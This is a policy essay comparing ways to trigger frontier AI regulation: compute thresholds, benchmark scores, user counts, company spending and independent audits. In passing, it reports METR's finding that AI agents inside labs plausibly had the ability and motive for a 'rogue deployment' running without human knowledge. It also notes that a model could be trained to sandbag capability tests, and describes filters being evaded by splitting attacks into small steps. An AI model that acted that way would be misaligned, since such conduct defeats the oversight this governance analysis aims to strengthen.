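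Executive Order 14110 came close to a pure filter, since it only required companies to report. The EU AI Act also requires providers to reduce risks and secure their models. Heim and Koessler concede that this may look like more than a compute threshold should do. They reply that the code of practice can tie specific safeguards to test results, and that a provider can drop the extra duties by showing that its model poses no systemic risk. In practice this is hard to do, since the burden of proof is on the provider.

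### What the number could do in court

Pistillo and colleagues add a legal reason for preferring compute to test results, which is that a company needs to know whether a law applies to it before it invests in a model. If the law applied to models with certain capabilities, the company could find out only after building the model. Even then, two competent testers could disagree, and a small difference between their results could decide whether the law applied.

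Pistillo and colleagues also think compute could matter where no statute mentions it. Suppose a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's computers and the hospital sues the developer for negligence. The case would depend largely on whether the developer could have foreseen such harm. They suggest that a court might treat training compute as one factor in deciding this, since scaling laws are well known and a developer that trains a much larger model has reason to expect a more capable one. It is also more foreseeable that skilled attackers will try to steal a more powerful model, so a court might expect its developer to provide more security.

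Compute could also help a court interpret a company's promises. If a developer publicly commits to protecting its models according to how capable they are, a model's FLOP count is some evidence of how much protection the developer promised for it. A developer that fell short might face a claim for false advertising. Pistillo and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that the US Food and Drug Administration could treat a large change in training compute as a sign that the AI in a medical device needs another review.

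These are suggestions about what courts and agencies might do. By the time of a trial, there would often be test results too, which would normally be better evidence of what the developer knew. The FLOP count would matter most against a developer that hadn't run any tests. But the developer of a small, dangerous model could defend itself by citing the model's low compute as a reason it hadn't expected harm.

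### Why not test every model?

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a Transformer essay from the following month, answers that finding out a system's actual risks requires testing it. Without a threshold, developers would have to run slow, expensive tests for dangerous capabilities on every new model, including thousands that plainly pose no such danger. OpenAI and Google could afford that, but many start-ups could not.

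Transformer limits the argument to "anticipated risks" from capabilities that models don't have yet but may soon develop. It predicts that these will appear first in the models trained with the most compute. A regulator could therefore set the threshold just above the current generation and test whatever crosses it. If the tests found nothing alarming, the regulator could raise the threshold for the next generation.

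Pistillo and colleagues give some reason to examine the largest models most closely. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. If abilities can appear abruptly, the largest model may be able to do things that nobody has thought to test for. Some researchers reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that a finer measure would show steady improvement. Pistillo and colleagues answer that all-or-nothing success is often what matters, since a calculation is either right or wrong.

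The point about start-ups is a good objection to testing everything, but it doesn't show that the filter has to be compute, because a law could also spare start-ups by exempting companies with low revenue. Transformer argues that alternatives such as the number of users or the money spent on a model are even weaker indicators of performance than compute, and that many are available only after release.

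Transformer also noted that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 might weaken the link between training compute and capability. It suggested counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or inference, or extending the law to any model whose capabilities match those of models above the threshold, though it called this second option "a bit of a fudge". That option would also bring back some of the testing that the threshold was meant to avoid, because someone would have to check whether models below the threshold matched those above it.

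### The premise that carries the most weight

The case for training compute depends most on the link between compute and capability. Compute's other properties make it convenient, but they don't make it a useful filter on their own. Parameter count is just as easy to measure, and developers know it just as early, yet Heim and Koessler reject it largely because it tracks risk less well. The claim that compute is hard to game also depends on this link, since using less compute hurts a developer only if it makes the model less capable. Regulators could make up for weaknesses elsewhere, for instance by adding a revenue test when training gets cheaper, but they would need a different filter if the largest training runs stopped producing the most capable models.

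Some of the people who made the case have since qualified it. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting pretraining compute only. Scaling laws described pretraining, they argued, and fine-tuning usually added very little. Recounting for every fine-tuned version would also be a burden. A year later, Heim was one of the four authors of the study by Erben and colleagues, which recommends counting, by default, all computation that directly updates the model's parameters. Erben and colleagues say that the correlation between pretraining compute and capability has weakened, and that a year earlier they would probably not have foreseen how much compute would move to post-training. (They also note that not every author agrees with every claim in the study, so it would be wrong to attribute each change to Heim.)

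*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) argues that regulators should also account for large-scale fine-tuning, the reuse of existing models and inference compute. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), which published the article by Pistillo and colleagues on its website, still called compute thresholds "an excellent initial filter" in comments to a California working group. But LawAI (2025) wanted lawmakers to combine them with exemptions, tiered requirements and capability evaluations. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Heim and Koessler were formerly based, warns that rapid growth in the compute used to run released models could undermine measures based on training compute.

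Erben and colleagues still consider compute the best available proxy, but they no longer recommend using a threshold to track a fixed level of capability. They would use it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any given time, which is one reason they favour a threshold above 10^25 FLOP. This use is easier to defend. Better methods reduce the compute needed for any given capability, but if all the leading developers adopt them and keep spending, the largest runs should still produce the leading models. The drawback is that the filter is no longer meant to catch small, efficient models with dangerous abilities. Erben and colleagues rely on the Commission's power to designate models individually to cover those.

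The EU has not adjusted its threshold to fit this narrower role. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold.

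## The case for capability, number of users or company size as the trigger

Raising the EU threshold would leave fewer models above it, but the threshold would still be measured in FLOP. Some critics want the law to use a different measure, such as a model's test scores, how many people use it or how much its developer spends on research.

Many of their arguments appear in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024). Sara Hooker then headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of Cohere, which develops language models. Some of the efficient small models in her examples are Cohere's own. Cohere also published a shorter version for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds* (Cohere, 2024). Erben and colleagues answer Hooker's main objections one by one in their study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC).

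### Hooker's objections and the replies

Hooker's central objection is that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, the best daily scores among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 39% to 77% in two years. Llama 3 8B easily beats Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters.

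These examples mostly compare model sizes, which are a poor guide to training compute. Qwen3-8B took over five times as much compute to train as GPT-3, though it has about a twentieth of the parameters. The leaderboard also left out closed models such as GPT-4, which were the strongest at the time. Transformer accepts that smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones but points out that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute.

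Erben and colleagues agree that smaller models will catch up with today's large ones, but reply that the Commission can designate such models under Article 51(1)(b) of the EU AI Act without lowering the threshold. Designation works for the largest models, but the threshold already covers those. To designate a small model, the Commission first needs evidence of what it can do, which a FLOP count won't provide, so Erben and colleagues largely concede Hooker's point for small models.

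Hooker also objects that neither the White House nor the EU gave a scientific reason for choosing 10^26 or 10^25 over some other number. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and leak more private training data, but these problems appear far below either threshold. Justifying a particular number would require predicting which dangerous abilities appear at which scale. Hooker says researchers can predict coding ability fairly well, but many other abilities improve erratically, and published scaling laws often rest on fewer than 100 models.

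Erben and colleagues agree that regulators should explain their numbers, but argue that they can do so without knowing at what point models become dangerous. If the threshold only has to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, a regulator can set it by looking at the largest training runs. This is a good answer, but it doesn't justify 10^25 FLOP in particular. It also makes the threshold depend partly on how many models the regulator has the staff to examine.

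Hooker finds the laws too vague about how to measure compute. For example, many products pass a request through several models in turn, and a regulator could either count each model's compute separately or add it all up. Erben and colleagues suggest estimating compute from the chips used and the hours they ran, which gives a consistent figure whatever the model's design. But this method doesn't resolve Hooker's harder question of whether several modest models working together should count as one.

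The replies are weakest on improvements made outside training. A developer can improve a model's answers without adding to its training compute, by using more inference compute or connecting the model to a search engine. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra inference compute could make a model below the threshold as powerful as those above it, although the gains may level off. Counting inference compute would also be difficult, because the total would depend on how people use the model.

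Erben and colleagues respond that a threshold aimed at developers doesn't cover these techniques because users of a model adopt them downstream. But developers also train and sell models that reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1. Hooker adds that better training data also reduces the compute a model needs. Erben and colleagues say that regulators should adjust the threshold to account for this, but elsewhere in the same study they advise lowering it only as a last resort because a lower threshold could bring in many old models. So in practice the Commission would again have to rely on designation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists inference, distillation and fine-tuning as ways to gain capability that thresholds can miss.

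One of Hooker's examples is a pair of models that used the same compute, only one of which had safety training. They would fall on the same side of the threshold despite posing different risks. This would be a serious flaw if the threshold were used to set the safeguards each model needed, but it is less of a problem if the threshold is only used to choose which models to test, because testing can reveal the difference.

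Finally, Hooker argues that a fixed number goes out of date. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. Erben and colleagues propose that a permanent expert body keep reviewing the threshold. That would answer the objection if the body acted on its reviews. But the AI Act already requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, and the Commission has not yet done so.

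### What Hooker would do instead

Hooker would keep compute as one part of an index that also includes other measures, such as benchmarks for specific risks. Regulators would examine the top 5% to 10% of models each year. The EU's poverty line is also relative, set at 60% of median income so that it rises with wages. Hooker would also compare models only with others of the same kind, since a biology model usually needs far less compute than a language model. Governments would have to specify how to count FLOP and say openly which risks they are worried about.

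A moving threshold would give regulators a fairly steady number of models to examine, which Hooker thinks would help new safety institutes build expertise. But the number depends on which models are ranked. The top 5% of 200 models is 10, while the top 5% of 5,000 is 250, so a regulator would first have to decide whether every minor variant counts. A developer also couldn't be sure in advance whether it would be above the threshold. Erben and colleagues raise this problem for thresholds that follow the largest known training run, and add that leading companies might time their disclosures to influence the threshold.

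Cohere suggests adding other criteria, including how many people a model may affect. Others have worked out detailed triggers based on capability, harmful behaviour, number of users and company spending.

| Trigger | What the regulator needs | When it is known | What it catches that compute misses | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Scores on a standard set of tests | Once there is a model to test | Small models that match the leaders | Abilities outside the tests |
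| Safety tests | Results of tests for harmful behaviour | Once there is a model to test | Weaker models with a specific dangerous ability | Dangers nobody has written a test for |
| Number of users | Monthly counts from companies that host models | After release | Ordinary models that influence millions of people | Unreleased and stolen models |
| Company spending | Research accounts and budgets | Before training | Risks from a company's staff, secrets and smaller models | Dangerous models from small companies |

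### Turning test scores into a cut-off

The AI Act already defines its strictest category by capability but doesn't specify how to measure capability. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), another JRC study, suggests a formula that combines several benchmark scores into one number.

For their example, they ran 33 models on four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GPQA-diamond has questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour. MATH-level-5 contains the hardest problems from a mathematics test, and HumanEval tests coding. (The full proposal adds two tests in which models carry out longer software and machine-learning tasks.)

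Hobbhahn and colleagues first put the four sets of scores on a common scale by subtracting each benchmark's average and dividing by its spread. They then use principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of the scores along which the models differ most. This sum accounts for 69% of the variation in the scores, and they interpret it as general capability. In terms of the original scores, written as fractions between 0 and 1, it is:

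score = 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The last term sets the average model's score to zero. The weights look uneven because scores vary more on some benchmarks than on others. On the common scale, each benchmark contributes between 23% and 26% of the total.

The regulator then picks a reference model that it considers borderline, and that model's score becomes the cut-off. Hobbhahn and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o as an illustration. In the order of the formula, it scored 43.9%, 73.5%, 47.6% and 90.2% on the four benchmarks:

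3.27 × 0.439 + 2.60 × 0.735 + 2.30 × 0.476 + 1.98 × 0.902 − 5.25 ≈ 0.98

Without rounding the weights, the result is 0.99. Llama 3.1 405B did slightly worse than GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro and MATH-level-5 and clearly worse on the other two. Its score of 0.52 is below the cut-off, even though its training compute is nearly four times the European threshold. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 scores 1.83, well above the cut-off, with about a third of the threshold's training compute. According to its developer, it uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

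In both cases, the formula is better than compute at finding the most capable models. But choosing GPT-4o as the reference is as much a policy judgement as choosing 10^25, and the choice also becomes outdated. The example uses data from February 2025, and by July, Hobbhahn and colleagues considered OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic reference. Tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 97% on HumanEval, which leaves little room to distinguish it from a better model. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend revising the tests and the cut-off every six months.

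To keep costs down, developers would run the tests in stages, starting with MMLU-Pro, which is cheap. A model that scored below 65% would need no further testing, so GPT-4o mini, at 63%, would take only that test. Stronger models would next take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, and only those that did well enough would go on to the expensive tests.

### How far to trust the scores

Hobbhahn and colleagues left out each benchmark in turn to check whether their choice of benchmarks affected the ranking of models. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, so the order of the models is fairly stable, at least among tests of this kind.

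The four tests may not cover every ability a regulator cares about. All are question-and-answer or short coding tests, and a model could do well on them and still be poor at planning a cyberattack, or the reverse. Studies also disagree on whether one, two or three underlying abilities explain benchmark results. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes this partly to changes in the models tested and partly to overly narrow sets of benchmarks.

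A model's score can depend heavily on the test conditions. DeepSeek-R1 was one of the strongest reasoning models of early 2025, but it ranked 31st of the 33 models and got 7% on GPQA-diamond because it kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge the error and describe their example as a proof of concept. Still, a developer that wanted a low score could produce the same result by setting the token limit too low, or could train the model to do badly on the tests.

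Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that regulators specify the test conditions and forbid training on the test questions. If the regulator got a much better result with the developer's stated method, the regulator's score would count. They also expect companies to avoid low scores because customers would take them as a sign of a bad model. This is plausible for a model on sale, but a company has no such reason to want a high score for a model it only uses internally.

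The main limitation is that capability scores come too late for duties that begin during training. Heim and Koessler conclude that it is misguided to argue over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds, since they see capability thresholds as a supplement to compute thresholds. That seems right for duties that begin during training, but less convincing for those that begin at release, when the scores are available.

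### Adding tests for harmful behaviour

High general capability doesn't always mean high risk, and a model with average general capability may still be good at a dangerous task. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) therefore proposes a dual trigger that combines capability scores with safety benchmarks, which test for specific harms. For example, Meta's CyberSecEval includes tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and OpenAI's MakeMePay tests whether one AI can persuade another to hand over money.

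Vanschoren would do this in two stages. All general-purpose models would take inexpensive capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of human control. Models above a minimum score would then take more demanding tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Models intended for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis would take the more demanding tests whatever their score.

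Vanschoren doesn't specify how the two kinds of result would combine. If a model had to be both highly capable and demonstrably harmful, a developer could keep a very capable model out of the category by training it to behave well in the tests. If either were enough, the trigger would also cover weaker models that are unusually willing or able to help an attacker, and much of Vanschoren's argument supports this version. Under the AI Act, though, the Commission would probably have to designate these weaker models individually, because they would lack the capabilities of the most advanced models.

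The first stage could also screen out some of the models that the second is supposed to find. A general-purpose model that reasons poorly but has learned a great deal about pathogens might score too low to continue and show no sign of manipulation, so nobody would give it the biology test.

The tests are at an early stage. One survey cited by Vanschoren covers 144 sets of safety tests, but many are very narrow, and many contain questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. Tests for cyberattacks are fairly mature, while those for manipulation and loss of control are not. Developers can also train a model to refuse the exact prompts in a public test, so AI Luminate, a benchmark that covers 12 types of hazard, keeps some of its prompts private.

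Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point to a more basic problem with using dangerous properties as a trigger. If discovering a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for it. Much of what the public knows about these risks comes from developers' own research, so such a trigger could leave regulators knowing less than they do now. Requiring all developers to run the same tests would reduce the problem, but it wouldn't encourage them to look for dangers the tests don't cover.

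### Counting users

A model can influence society without being especially capable. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on bias. If a chatbot tends to argue against AI regulation when users ask about it, one conversation makes little difference, but millions could shift public opinion. A widely used model could also reinforce gender stereotypes through the stories it writes, or spread misconceptions about climate change. Röttger and colleagues consider these harms less severe than those people fear from the most capable models, but almost certain to be happening already.

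They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Someone who types a question into a chatbot counts, but someone who reads an article written by the chatbot doesn't, since otherwise nearly every internet user would count. Every month, companies that host models would report three figures for each one:

- the number of registered users who sent it more than a set number of requests
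- the number of internet addresses from which people without an account did the same
- the number of customers who did so through an API, a connection that lets other software use the model.

The regulator would then add up the figures from all the companies that host the same model. Suppose 3 million people in the EU use a developer's chatbot, and another 500,000 use a homework app that runs on the same model through the API. The developer's API figures count the app as a single customer. If the app's owner also reports its users, the regulator gets the correct total of about 3.5 million. People who use both the chatbot and the app are counted twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect this to have a negligible effect.

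Public data can't replace these reports. Download counts reflect a model's popularity, not how many people use it in a given month. Surveys don't work well because people may know that they use ChatGPT but not which model is behind it. Röttger and colleagues expect that companies with thousands of users would have to report, which would cover hundreds of companies. They expect that a model's reach might start to matter at millions of users. They would collect reports for several months before fixing either number.

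A user count comes too late for duties that should apply before release, and it misses models that a company uses only internally. If each version counts as a separate model, as it does for Röttger and colleagues, a developer could keep each model's count low by spreading its users over several versions. A regulator could prevent this by adding up the users of all versions that come from one pretraining run, since the Commission already treats those versions as a single model.

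A trigger based on the number of users would also cover popular models that are not especially capable, and some of the current duties may not suit them. Röttger and colleagues looked at a draft of the EU's code of practice and found that some of its measures, such as protecting a model from theft, mainly address the risks of very capable models. Others, such as the required report on a model's risks, are general enough to cover bias. A count of users would therefore make more sense as a trigger for duties designed around bias and misinformation than as a replacement for compute in the current law.

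### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, propose a legal trigger based on the developer instead of the model. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The amount is only illustrative, and a legislature could choose a different one or count only spending on compute. Unlike the revenue tests in current US state laws, their test would apply even if the company had never trained a model above 10^26 FLOP.

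A compute threshold can miss small but capable models such as OpenAI's o1-mini. Released in September 2024, this reasoning model did better than many leading models at mathematics and coding, although its training compute was almost certainly below 10^26 FLOP. A trigger based on a company's spending would cover OpenAI and therefore all of its models, regardless of size.

It would also cover dangers that don't come from any one model. A spy might steal an algorithm that lets a rival build powerful models, or an employee might sabotage the systems meant to keep models under control. Models can also be more dangerous in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable autonomous agent that has no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Neither might cause concern when tested separately, but together they could pose a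 serious risk.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. Regulators approve medicines one product at a time, which makes sense because a manufacturer's actions usually don't make a medicine more dangerous after it has shipped. In a bank, though, a failure of internal controls can make a safe financial product risky overnight. They see AI as closer to banking because developers keep changing their models and have to defend them against new attacks. The comparison works best for models that a company runs on its own computers, because a developer has much less control over a model once it has been published for anyone to download.

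A regulator could apply a spending trigger early, since companies know their budgets before they start training. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect it to need fewer updates than a compute threshold because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. They estimate that five to ten companies in the United States are developing such systems. A fixed threshold of $1 billion would still cover more companies over time if spending across the industry kept rising.

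Research spending is also hard to define, which is their own criticism of compute thresholds. A company may use the same chips for training models and serving customers, and its engineers may work on both research and products. Erben and colleagues raise a similar objection to thresholds based on the cost of training a model, since it is unclear whether to include salaries and failed experiments. This matters less for a company that spends $20 billion a year, which is over the threshold however its spending is counted. A company spending close to $1 billion could relabel research as product development or move it to a partner, so the law would need to treat related companies as one, as California's revenue test does.

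A spending threshold can miss dangerous work at small companies. If a start-up spent $5 million fine-tuning an open model until it was good at designing pathogens, it would be far below the threshold. A compute threshold would probably miss it too, and so would a count of users. Only a test of what the model can do would reveal the problem, and someone would need a reason to run it. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules for models and for particular uses still have a place alongside their trigger.

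According to Lawfare, the US executive branch is also considering regulating AI companies through a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that would enforce its own rules on all frontier developers with the force of law. A government supervisor and the federal courts would hear appeals. The body would still need to define a frontier developer, which would again mean choosing between compute, capability and spending.

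Under a spending trigger, the regulator would know which companies to supervise but not yet how well they manage their risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan want the rules to cover, for example, how a company protects its algorithms, guards against insider threats and monitors its internal use of models. A regulator can't learn much about these from a benchmark and would need access to the company's records and staff.

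## The case for audits as the main instrument

Some people want regulators to rely mainly on independent audits, and to use numbers such as training compute only to decide whom to audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) sets out the most detailed version of this view.

One proposal would have auditors verify what a company claims about the safety and security of its AI, and judge its systems and practices against the law, industry practice and the company's own policies. It would apply to developers of frontier AI, which it defines as general-purpose AI that is at most a year behind the best. The auditors would look at deliberate misuse, accidents such as an AI system deleting important files, theft of the model, and harm to users who become emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

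Several co-authors work for organisations that already assess AI companies, so they have a stake in the idea. The lead author, Miles Brundage, launched AVERI, a think tank that promotes such audits. He writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the group plans some pilot audits but isn't trying to become the auditor itself.

### Why publishing more information isn't enough

Making companies publish more would cost less than auditing them. But Brundage and colleagues object that companies have good reason to keep some details secret, since a full account of how a model might help someone make a biological weapon would itself be dangerous. Outsiders also struggle to interpret what companies do publish, because a company may report a test result without the conditions of the test, or leave out a worse result.

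Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much can depend on private details. The company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the private version. It calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement wasn't false, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the estimate was to 2.

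Even a law built on disclosure needs someone to check what companies disclose. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, says the law lets companies design their own risk management while government bodies verify their claims. The report concludes that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

### Why auditors should examine the whole company

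An auditor can assess one product correctly and still misjudge the company, because a developer may have dozens of versions of its models, including some that only its own staff use. For example, the research model with the broadest confirmed role in the July break-in at Hugging Face was used only inside OpenAI, so an audit of OpenAI's public products would have missed it.

A model can also become riskier without further training, for instance if the company connects it to a new tool or relaxes a filter. Safeguards that work in a single conversation may fail when an attacker splits a harmful task into innocent-looking questions and sends them from several accounts. Even if the public service is well secured, a thief who copies the model from a poorly protected server can run it without the company's safeguards. At least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen, according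 to Brundage and colleagues.

They want the lead auditor to examine the company's computing hardware and its governance as well as its AI systems. If the company can't account for a large amount of computing time, for example, it may have carried out an undisclosed training run. Interviews might reveal that staff routinely skip a check that the written policy requires.

Some companies have internal audit teams, made up of employees who are somewhat independent of the teams that build the products. They know the company well and can work there all year. Brundage and colleagues still consider them too dependent on the company to provide credible assurance on their own.

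### Four levels of assurance

An audit opinion based on three weeks of testing deserves less confidence than one based on three years inside the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how far readers can rely on an audit.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor can support | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with some filters off; a few internal documents and interviews | The system has no glaring problems, if the company's statements are true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
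| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial view of how key systems work internally; safety documents, decision records and compute records; interviews across departments | The company follows its stated practices in the areas sampled, if it isn't deliberately deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and detailed logs; authority to examine any system or decision | The company has no major undisclosed training runs or significant safety gaps | Several million dollars a year |
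| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company's claims hold even if it has tried hard to deceive the auditors | Several million dollars a year |

A high assurance level means that the auditor is confident in its conclusions, not that the company is safe. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

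At AAL-1, an auditor might report that in three weeks it found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This is weak evidence about the company's other systems, and may soon be out of date even for that one. At AAL-2, the auditor might repeat some of the company's own tests, check that customers get the same model the auditor examined, and confirm that the company followed its release procedure. These checks should expose sloppy work and selective reporting, but probably not a determined effort to hide something.

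AAL-3 would give auditors a continuous view of training and deployment, including major decisions as the company makes them. AAL-4 comes close to arms control, with several separate teams inspecting the company and testing some of its chips for tampering. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments might eventually need this level to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

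In January 2026, only AAL-1 was ready for use. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be possible by mid-2026, and the two higher levels perhaps during 2027 if investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

### One audit from scope to published opinion

Suppose a developer claims that its new model can't help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack, that its filters stop users from trying, and that it protects the model well against theft. It hires an auditor to check these claims at AAL-2.

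The developer and the auditor first sign a contract that specifies the claims, the systems to examine and the auditor's rights. The auditor writes down the planned tests and what would count as a failure before seeing any results, so that neither side can change the criteria later. The auditor also insists on examining an unfiltered version that the developer's researchers use.

The auditor's team then works in the developer's offices or on secure laptops. The developer agrees not to watch the tests or train its models on the questions. The auditor also hides distinctive strings of text in the questions to help show later whether a model was trained on them.

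With the filters off, the team asks the model to break into a set of test computers. It succeeds more often than the developer reported, because the developer had given it too few attempts. With the filters on, the model refuses direct requests but helps when the testers divide the attack into small steps. The auditor's security specialists copy part of the model using an engineer's stolen password. Release records and interviews show that a manager approved the launch before the safety team had finished its tests.

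The auditor has found a dangerous capability, a weak safeguard, a security hole and a safety procedure that the company didn't follow. None of the four affects the model's FLOP count.

The developer then gets a chance to correct factual errors and provide missing evidence. It fixes the security hole, and the auditor tests the repair. The auditor records the developer's objections, and the two can go to arbitration if they still disagree. If the developer refused access to something without a good reason, the auditor should count that against it.

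The final report states what the auditor examined and left out, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and the recommended fixes. The board gets the full report, and the public gets a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. The report also states when its conclusions stop being valid, for instance if the developer gives the model new tools.

### Audits and outside reviews so far

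No company has yet gone through a published audit as thorough as that one, but outsiders have done parts of it. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR saw unredacted material, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

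At the time, most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. Those with special access rarely had it for more than a few weeks, and Brundage and colleagues knew of only one staff interview.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the report didn't adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but its own tests of the model had since provided more evidence.

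METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a broader investigation, in which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. A regulator could not have learned this from a compute figure or a test of a public product.

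METR's deepest look inside a single company came later in the year. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

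METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The work resembled AAL-2 in its duration and range of evidence, but METR examined only one kind of risk, not the whole company.

Other outside reviews are much lighter. For their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or redacted any part of it, though it made no redactions. After either kind of review, a company can truthfully say that outsiders reviewed its safety work, which is a good reason to state the level of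 assurance.

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors and form internal teams that monitor model safety, both by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. But the commitments are voluntary and include no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

### What happens after a bad finding

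In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper and colleagues examined how companies responded to outside evaluations. They collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026, and 179 of the findings met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings they could track, but only one case involved binding action.

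The figures weaken the case for relying on outside scrutiny alone, although they cover many evaluations that were not audits, and companies may have fixed some of the problems without saying so. Casper and colleagues recommend formal mechanisms for companies to respond to findings and for others to check the fixes. An audit law would therefore need to specify what a company must do after a bad report and who can enforce this.

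*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a forum post, objects more fundamentally that such regimes let companies carry on until someone else proves that a particular system is dangerous. It argues that the companies should bear the burden of proof. Audits can partly meet this objection, because an auditor can find that a company's evidence doesn't support its safety claim without having to prove that the model is dangerous. METR found this in its review of the February report, although it accepted the claim because of other evidence. But such a finding shifts the burden only if the company has to wait for the auditor's approval, and METR had no power to block anything.

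### Too few auditors, and who pays them

Audits also need qualified people, who are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. During its eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR spent about half a person-year of work, mostly on one question about one company, and the answer was still uncertain.

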